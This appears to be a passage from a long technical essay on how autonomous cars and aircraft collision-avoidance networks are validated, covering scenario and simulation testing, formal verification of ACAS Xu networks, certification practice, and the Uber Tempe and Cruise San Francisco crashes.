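Suppose a tester has a complete catalogue of 100 logical scenarios and two hypothetical cars to test. The tester puts each car through 100 concrete versions of each scenario, sampled according to how often they occur in traffic, for a total of 10,000 runs per car. Each car has one fault, which makes it crash in one in 1,000 versions of a single scenario. For car A, that scenario is an ordinary cut-in, which makes up a tenth of the scenarios the car meets in traffic, while for car B it is a rare one that makes up a millionth.

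| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the catalogue | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of passing all 10,000 runs | 90% | 90% |
| Share of driving that the faulty scenario makes up | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Crashes per scenario met | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Both cars will probably get the same perfect report, though car A crashes 100,000 times as often as the other. If a car meets one scenario per mile, car A crashes about 50 times as often as American drivers, based on their rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The tester would need about 158,000 crash-free cut-ins drawn from real traffic, instead of 100, to show with 95% confidence that cut-ins alone do not make a car's crash rate higher than the human rate.

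The weights depend on where the car is used as well as on the car itself. If car A moves to a city where cut-ins are twice as common, its crash rate doubles, even though its software and test report are the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) therefore describes each place of use by a probability distribution over scenarios instead of a list of them. This distribution is hard to estimate because new roads and roadworks keep changing it, and because it includes the frequencies of the rarest events, for which there is the least data.

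People who designed scenario methods knew that frequency mattered. In *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*, Hungar (2018) proposed a chart that rates each hazard by exposure, criticality and severity and then sums the risks. ISO 21448 offers a stopping rule for road tests that is essentially the RAND calculation with hazardous events in place of deaths. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that this rule works only if the test routes sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, including the unknown ones. Validation therefore needs both a mileage argument and a coverage argument.

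### Finding faults and estimating risk

Software engineers distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults to repair, from acceptance testing, which estimates how well the finished product will work. Engineers doing debug testing can choose tests by any method that finds faults. An assessor estimating a failure rate must draw tests from the operational profile, or know how the tests differ from it and correct for that. Scenario testing mostly resembles debug testing, while mileage testing mostly resembles acceptance testing.

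Finding more faults may make a car only slightly safer. Adams, studying large IBM systems, found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues put their share at over 60%, while Littlewood and Strigini put it at about a third. Either way, a team can spend its time on faults that hardly matter. Repairing a hundred 5,000-year faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as repairing a single 5-year fault.

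It might still seem that deliberately chosen scenarios must beat random driving at finding faults. Zhao and colleagues adapted a model from software testing to check this. They assume that the car has one fault, and that once a test triggers it, engineers remove it completely without adding another. If the fault makes the car fail in a fraction q of real scenarios, then after t scenarios of ordinary driving the expected failure rate is

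q(1 − q)ᵗ.

After scenario testing, it is q times the chance that every chosen test missed the fault. The location of the fault determines which of the two is lower.

If a fault is equally likely to appear in every logical scenario, as a general weakness in recognising pedestrians might be, scenario testing outperforms random driving only when each chosen test is more likely to trigger the fault than a random stretch of driving is. If the fault appears in only one of n scenarios and the tester divides the runs equally among them, scenario testing outperforms random driving when that scenario makes up less than 1/n of real driving.

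In the example of the two cars, 1/n is 1%. Car A's fault is in cut-ins, which make up 10% of driving. Scenario testing uses 100 of its 10,000 runs on cut-ins, which gives it a 10% chance of finding the fault. The 10,000 scenarios met in ordinary driving would include about 1,000 cut-ins, which gives a 63% chance. For car B, scenario testing still has a 10% chance of finding the fault, while ordinary driving has almost none. But car B's fault causes one crash in a billion scenarios, so finding it reduces the risk very little unless the crash is exceptionally deadly.

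In practice, testers rarely sample at random within a scenario. If they can pick out difficult cut-ins that raise the chance of triggering car A's fault from 0.1% to 5% per run, 100 runs will find the fault more than 99% of the time. This seems to be the best case for scenario testing, though it depends on whether the cut-ins that testers consider difficult are also difficult for the car.

### Making rare events common

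Tests that concentrate on difficult cases expose the car to far more danger than it would meet on the road, so a simple crash count overstates its real crash rate. Importance sampling, a statistical technique, corrects for this. The simulator makes dangerous events more frequent by a known factor, and the analyst reduces the weight of each resulting crash by the same factor.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the car crashes in half of those cut-ins. Simulating natural traffic would produce one crash per 200,000 encounters. If the simulator makes the dangerous cut-in happen in one encounter out of ten, 10,000 times the natural rate, 1,000 encounters yield about 50 crashes. Counting each as 1/10,000 of a crash gives 0.005 crashes per 1,000 encounters, so the tester gets the same rate of one in 200,000 from far fewer runs.

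In 2018 O'Kelly and colleagues applied this idea to a complete driving system in simulation, using a search that made the traffic more dangerous step by step. In 2023 Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward, to train the surrounding cars to choose when to make a dangerous move. They trained only on the critical moments. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, report a resulting speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

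The correction works only if the analyst knows how often each event occurs naturally, which comes from a model of human driving. To decide which events to make more common, Liu and colleagues also use a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the automated car, and pick the manoeuvres most likely to cause a crash. If the car has a weakness that no human shares, the simulator does not raise the frequency of the events that expose it. Those crashes stay as rare in the simulation as on real roads, and the estimated crash rate leaves them out until one occurs.

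### What TeraSim found about Autoware

TeraSim, a traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, models realistic traffic and deliberately makes it more dangerous. Sun and colleagues used it to test Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a virtual copy of the university's Mcity test track. After about 6,000 runs and 936 hours of simulation, they estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate.

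This estimate covers Autoware's planner, the part that decides where to drive. The researchers replaced perception with ground truth, giving the planner the correct position of every surrounding object and the state of every traffic light. The test therefore excluded all hazards that begin with the sensors, such as a camera failing to detect a cyclist in low sun. Real sensors would probably have made the result worse. Autoware is also a research platform and may well perform worse than commercial systems, so the figure cannot be generalized to all driverless cars.

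In a newer study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) again gave Autoware perfect perception and found 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles over about 3,500 laps, around 1,000 times the human rate. The earlier ratio was about twice as high, partly because it used a human benchmark of 1.86 crashes per million miles instead of 3.00. Against the new benchmark, the earlier result would have been about 1,400 times the human rate.

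Liu and colleagues also gave the same software, Autoware, a conventional scenario test of 14 driving skills. The skills cover the crash types that account for 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county. Autoware failed eight of the 14. It passed the cut-in test, which ran 36 cases three times each, without a collision, but it overreacted in 81% of the cases.

A crash in the TeraSim runs shows the danger of overreacting. A car cut in front of Autoware, which braked hard to a complete stop. The other car drove away, Autoware started moving again very slowly, and the driver behind failed to react and ran into it. The cut-in test includes only the first two cars and ends once they can no longer collide, so Autoware could score perfectly on it and still be hit from behind in this way.

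The longer runs also exposed a fault in a small roundabout. When another car edged in at a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. This happened only in a narrow range of positions, which a grid of test points can miss. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

### Edge cases from language models

Developers have begun to use language models to invent the scenarios. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a model drafts formal specifications in a notation that describes how quantities such as distance change over time, and software generates the traffic from these specifications. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, automate the whole cycle on a laptop. One language model proposes scenarios,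 a different one criticises them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. The program then requests similar scenarios if one causes enough failures, or something new if it doesn't.

The researchers tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators and ran every scenario 50 times. The language models' scenarios caused more failures and collisions. The written descriptions of these scenarios also helped to trace the problem to dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point.

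The same scenarios covered less of the space. The language models usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit despite their instructions. The random generators often produced emptier rooms, which weakens the comparison because some of the extra failures may come from crowding rather than clever placement. A random generator that always used ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have helped to separate the two effects.

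Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no absolute measure of coverage, and they recommend it as a supplement to random testing. It also yields no failure rate. With importance sampling, the analyst knows by what factor each danger has been made more frequent and can weight crashes accordingly. Nobody knows how often a scenario invented by a language model would occur on a real road, so a crash in one cannot be weighted. Such scenarios are useful for debugging because a crash shows that a fault exists, but even a thousand runs without a crash don't show how much risk remains.

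### From the simulator to the road

Every simulated result depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving conditions. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of rare and dangerous scenarios and listed the gap between simulation and reality among the limitations that researchers report. The gap arises partly because simulated cameras and radar don't fail exactly as real ones do, and simulated drivers don't behave exactly like people. Some newer simulators use a world model, a neural network that generates the scene as the test proceeds. Sun and colleagues warn that these models increasingly break the laws of physics as a simulation gets longer, so *WM-Cov* (2026) adds a check on generated tests before they count as evidence.

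A simulation's close match with real crash statistics can be less reassuring if the simulation was tuned to produce it. Liu and colleagues adjusted the errors of the human drivers in their simulated Mcity, such as failing to notice a neighbouring car, until the crashes matched real statistics. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the real data, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the traffic is realistic. However, the match mainly shows that the tuning worked, and it is weaker evidence about how people would behave around a driverless car that stops without warning.

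Track tests can check the simulator, but they are slow. Liu and colleagues ran a Tesla through ten cases at Mcity with a dummy car and a dummy child, and the Tesla passed all ten. They meant this only as a demonstration. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues propose treating a simulator's fidelity as a testable statistical claim. A tester estimates the failure rate once from real driving and once from simulation. The simulator qualifies if the two estimates differ by less than a tolerance ε, with confidence of at least 1 − α.

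In the example, the failures are near misses, and the road and simulator rates must agree to within two percentage points (ε) with 95% confidence. Near misses occur in 17 of 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 in the simulator (2.25%). Allowing for chance, the confidence that the rates agree to within two points is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it only to 91%, so the engineers improve the simulator. The new version gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), which is just enough to meet the 95% requirement. They then run it 50,000 times and obtain a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

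That narrow interval describes the simulator. Applying it to the road requires adding a tolerance of two percentage points on either side, which widens it to roughly 0.7% to 5%. Running the simulator another million times would barely narrow this range, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about how closely the simulator matches the road, and only more real driving or a better simulator can reduce that.

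The test is nearly useless for rare events such as crashes, which matter most. If crashes occur once in a million scenarios, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produces a crash will match them perfectly. The simulated and real failure rates can also agree when the failures themselves are quite different. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, and Zhao and colleagues say that proving a simulator faithful also requires evidence about its physical models and how well it was built. They also note that missing a real hazard is more serious than simulating a false one, because it can get people killed rather than just waste engineers' time.

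A proposed Bayesian argument would let simulation results support a safety claim more directly. The assessor would state a probability, say 95%, that the failure rate on the road is no worse than in the simulator. The assessor could then count simulated runs as evidence about the real car, using the same reasoning that lets mileage from one software version count towards the next, and include the remaining 5% of doubt in the result. Nobody has yet worked this out for very rare failures, and the 95% would need its own evidence.

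## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance: what formal proof can guarantee

A grid of simulated tests can miss a narrow band of failures between its points. Formal verification can rule out such a band by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region. Much of the research on proving properties of neural networks has used the same example, an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells drones how to avoid other aircraft.

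ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees. Engineers originally computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

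Seven variables describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which network is used. The other five are the network's inputs, namely the distance to the intruder (ρ), the angle at which it appears (θ), its heading relative to the drone's (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network has 300 computing units in six layers between its inputs and its outputs. It gives each possible advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

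Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many leave gaps between the tested values.

### A property and its proof

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and built a solver to check them. The third property states that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it applies to every input with

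1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(drone) ≥ 980, v(intruder) ≥ 960,

and requires that

y(clear) > min{y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right)},

where y is the score. At least one turn must therefore score lower than "clear of conflict".

The solver searches for a violation, an input in the region for which "clear" scores no higher than any of the turns. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

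The network's units make it hard to verify. Each one computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is active and passes it on. Otherwise the unit is inactive and passes on zero. This function, max(0, x), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Both cases are linear, so once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then find a violation or show that there is none. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

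A toy network from the Reluplex paper shows how a solver can avoid trying them all. It has one input x, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output y = a + b. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The solver assumes the opposite, y > 1. Simple bounds don't contradict this, because a and b can each be as large as 1, which would seem to allow y = 2. So the solver splits on a:

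- If a is active, x is at least 0 and a = x. Then −x is at most 0, which makes b zero. The output is x, which cannot exceed 1.
- If a is inactive, x is at most 0 and a = 0. Then b = −x, and the output is −x, which cannot exceed 1 either.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so the property holds. Splitting on a also settled b, and the same thing happened on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks. After the solver had split on about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds often fixed all the rest.

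Reluplex also delays splitting. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables, allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs them as it searches. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. For the head-on property, the deepest chain of splits averaged 22. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, and the solver's worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of units, so other cases could need many more splits.

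### From hours to seconds

Earlier tools designed for neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex handled 300, but a selection of its results shows that it was slow.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Same kind of encounter: "clear" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
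| Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" again | Counterexample for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

These times are now out of date. The annual competition for neural network verifiers still includes the ten properties, as 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of them, PyRAT, proved the first property in the table for all 45 networks in under three seconds each. Part of the speedup comes from graphics processors. The leading tools also calculate bounds for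 whole layers at once and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

The field is growing too. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Two people produced the 2026 runner-up, a verifier called Vibecheck, in two months, using an AI coding tool to write it.

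Tools can now prove some properties of networks much larger than an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 parameters. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But size alone predicts difficulty poorly. On a set of much smaller image networks, which the organisers chose partly because earlier runs had timed out, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 queries.

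### Whether the property is the right one

A proof is only as useful as the property it proves. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to the second property in the table for 35 networks, but later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, so the property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may keep turning for a while even when the intruder is far away.

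The head-on property has the opposite weakness, because a drone can satisfy it and still collide. In the region the property covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, this is far too little, since engineers count anything within 500 feet horizontally as a near mid-air collision. The property is still a reasonable check on the network.

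The proof also covers only how the network responds to its inputs, not whether those inputs are accurate. If a sensor reports an intruder at 1,700 feet when it is really at 1,200, the proof applies to the network's response to 1,700 feet, which may be wrong for the real encounter. The sensor's accuracy needs separate evidence.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds thousands of numbers, and different hardware may add them in a different order, which can change the result.

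Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and repaired its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) pointed out that somebody could design a network to exploit the errors a verifier ignores.

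A verifier that accounts for its own rounding can still be wrong about the network in use, because the deployed computer may produce a slightly different output from the exact mathematical one that the verifier correctly bounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

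A developer is unlikely to train such a switch into a network by accident. The danger is greater when a manufacturer or regulator has to accept a network from a supplier it does not fully trust. One remedy is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers, which avoids this kind of rounding.

Tools can also give conflicting results on ordinary networks when an output lies very close to the limit. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property without any tolerance when run on a fixed software version.

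Verifiers can also have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that users need not trust the verifier.

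### Aircraft and network together

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision develops over many seconds, as the drone turns and the network issues new advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analysed the aircraft and the networks as one system.

They worked backwards from collisions, defined as states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into small cells. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory, and checked whether the networks would have issued that advisory there. They then repeated the step from those earlier states. If a chain reaches a point where no earlier state is possible, the collision at its end cannot happen. If the chain leads back to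 a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system first becomes active, the collision can happen from a normal start.

To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. The rounding itself could cause a collision, so they made it finer until they found collisions in the original system too.

They found these collisions even though they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Under stricter assumptions about the drone's speed, they could prove the rounded version safe. The results apply to an early prototype, but they show that even a long list of proved properties about single advisories may not guarantee collision avoidance.

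### Why "recognise every pedestrian" is harder to state

The head-on property is easy to write down because each input is a physical quantity. A pedestrian detector instead receives a picture made up of perhaps a million pixel values. Nobody can write inequalities that pick out exactly the pictures that contain a pedestrian, because nobody has a complete description of one.

Researchers often prove a more modest property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at a picture x if it gives the same label to every picture x′ with

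‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ,

meaning that no pixel value differs by more than δ. This covers slight noise in the camera. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by much more than a typical δ, and a proof about one photograph does not extend to somebody who looks different.

Even this property often fails or is hard to prove. One network in the 2026 competition, specially trained to be robust, classified 84% of the pictures in a standard test set correctly. For only 66% of the pictures could α,β-CROWN prove that the answer was correct and would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. In another test, on three networks for road signs, the tools proved none of the 45 queries and found counterexamples to 36. The most accurate of these networks had recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary testing.

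Another approach is to describe the scene with a few numbers and have a second network generate the image. One competition benchmark uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. An image generator supplies those images from four inputs, which are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Because the combined network has only these four inputs, a region of inputs is again easy to describe. Nine tools settled all 60 queries about whether the steering stayed close to that of a simpler model, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which raises the same question as a simulator does about how well they match real camera images.

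Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, favour statistical guarantees instead. They weight the network's errors by the operational profile, which describes how often each input is expected in use. Engineers can state a requirement such as "miss no more than one pedestrian in a million", but checking it brings back the problems of testing for rare failures. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real application, because failures are so easy to find.

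### What aviation certification expects

DO-178C, aviation's main guidance for software, relies heavily on tracing requirements to code and code back to requirements, and on structural coverage measures such as branch coverage. Code that no requirements-based test reaches may do something nobody intended.

Requirements tracing and code coverage suit learned networks as badly in aircraft as in cars. No engineer can point to the numbers in an ACAS Xu network that make a drone turn right when an intruder comes from the left. Counting the states of the network's units instead of lines of code is also of little use to an assessor, because a modest set of encounters might put nearly every unit into both states while trying a negligible fraction of the combinations. Bensalem and colleagues add that, unlike variables in ordinary software, individual units have no clear meaning, so coverage figures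 may be unrelated to the property being tested.

ACAS Xu has one advantage over most learned systems, such as pedestrian detectors, because its network can be checked against a lookup table that serves as a specification. The counterexample in the last row of the results table is an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address the disagreement.

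The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence about the learning process, including the quality of the data and how well the trained model performs on new inputs. Proofs can supply part of this evidence, and EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined this use of formal methods in a 2023 joint report. ED-324/ARP6983, from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, also deals with machine learning in aircraft products.

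Collins also contributed a benchmark to the competition, using networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of its properties require the estimate to stay stable when sensor readings change slightly, and others require it to lie within a given range under given conditions. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A proof links a requirement directly to the behaviour of the whole network, so nobody has to explain each learned number. It can also help rule out unintended behaviour, which is the purpose of structural coverage, but only if someone has written a property about that behaviour.

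### Reactions, rules and principles

Some parts of an autonomous system are easier to verify than its neural networks. Fisher and colleagues propose dividing the system into three layers and deciding separately how to certify each one. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level responses, such as keeping a car in its lane. The rules layer contains explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light. The principles layer contains more abstract priorities for when the rules conflict or don't fit the situation.

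The rules layer suits formal verification best, because engineers can write its rules in logic and check every decision that follows from them. In the reactions layer, they can prove properties of small networks with meaningful inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but camera-based perception still depends largely on testing. In the principles layer, they can prove that a system follows a stated order of priorities, but not that the order is morally right. Fisher and colleagues note, for example, that German law at the time did not allow a car to break the speed limit to save a life, on the grounds that nobody may endanger one person to save another.

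Separating the layers also helps an investigator explain a system's behaviour. A car may speed because it has misread the limit, or because it has decided that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The first problem requires better perception, but the second requires someone to examine the car's priorities. Turning the law into rules for the middle layer remains difficult. Fisher and colleagues found that nobody could yet translate written standards into formal specifications that a verification tool could use.

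A 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes several systems in which verification covers only some parts. Researchers verified the networks that interpret sonar images for an underwater cable-following vehicle, and some aspects of how the whole vehicle behaves. They still needed simulation, and monitors that check the vehicle while it runs, because currents are hard to predict and sonar gives limited information. Another team used formal methods to check the high-level decisions of a robot that helps in the home.

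Farrell and colleagues conclude that current practice still largely copies methods for conventional machines. They call for better ways to model unpredictable surroundings and components whose inner workings are hidden, and for evidence that would satisfy both certifiers and the public. Some of the other problems they list already have solutions that industry rarely uses. They attribute this partly to a divide between research communities, in which specialists in formal methods often lack detailed industrial cases to work on and many people who build robots and software agents do not know what the methods can already do.

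## Two crashes that testing did not prevent: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

Proofs, simulations and road tests can check only the behaviour that somebody thought to examine. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi ran over another in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Investigators found no hardware failure in either car. In both cases the designers had badly specified how the car should behave in the situation it met, and the company also had organisational failings.

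### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber was testing a driving system it had fitted to a Volvo XC90, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed in front of it where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

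| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
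| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions, so it lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary.

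The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay that Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave her no alert. After the delay, the system was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision altogether, and otherwise to sound an alert and begin slowing gently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

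Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than the time left, so it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched that feature off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, the Volvo braking system avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved both compatibility problems before it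 resumed testing that December.

### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limitations. The NTSB found that a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip and that she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

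The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed, as did Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there after taking drugs. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

Uber originally put two operators in each test car. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who had those duties, lacked experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing.

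### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The Cruise car had nobody inside. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultants Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that both reports showed the company as favourably as possible.

The Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane had just pulled away from a green light when a woman entered the crosswalk ahead against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way when the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

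Oncoming traffic then blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph. Cruise's software had checked whether she or the Nissan might enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might collide with each other. About two seconds after the Nissan hit her, she landed on the road 21.5 feet in front of the Cruise car. Exponent calculated that the car could still have avoided her if it had braked at that moment. It sent the braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

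Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman replies that a computer can react faster, and that the car had already detected the Nissan hitting her. He also objects that Exponent sometimes excuses the car by holding it to human standards and sometimes by treating it as an immature machine.

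The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced this movement to the software's wrong inference about where the car had hit her. The software located collisions using the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. Immediately before the impact, the lidars, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a collision on the side of the car.

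For a side collision, the software chose a less severe response than an emergency stop, which was to pull over in the outermost lane and reach a minimal risk condition there, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so it moved off to find an acceptable place to stop. Recognising the woman more reliably as a pedestrian would not have changed this response, because after a collision the software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

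The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended early because the woman's body resisted one of the wheels, and the resulting mismatch in wheel-speed readings triggered a stop. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time.

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. According to interview notes, one assistant said they could "see and hear the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel could not interview the assistants quoted in the notes.

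### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before that day's meetings with officials. While preparing for the meeting with NHTSA, staff called the movement the "biggest issue".

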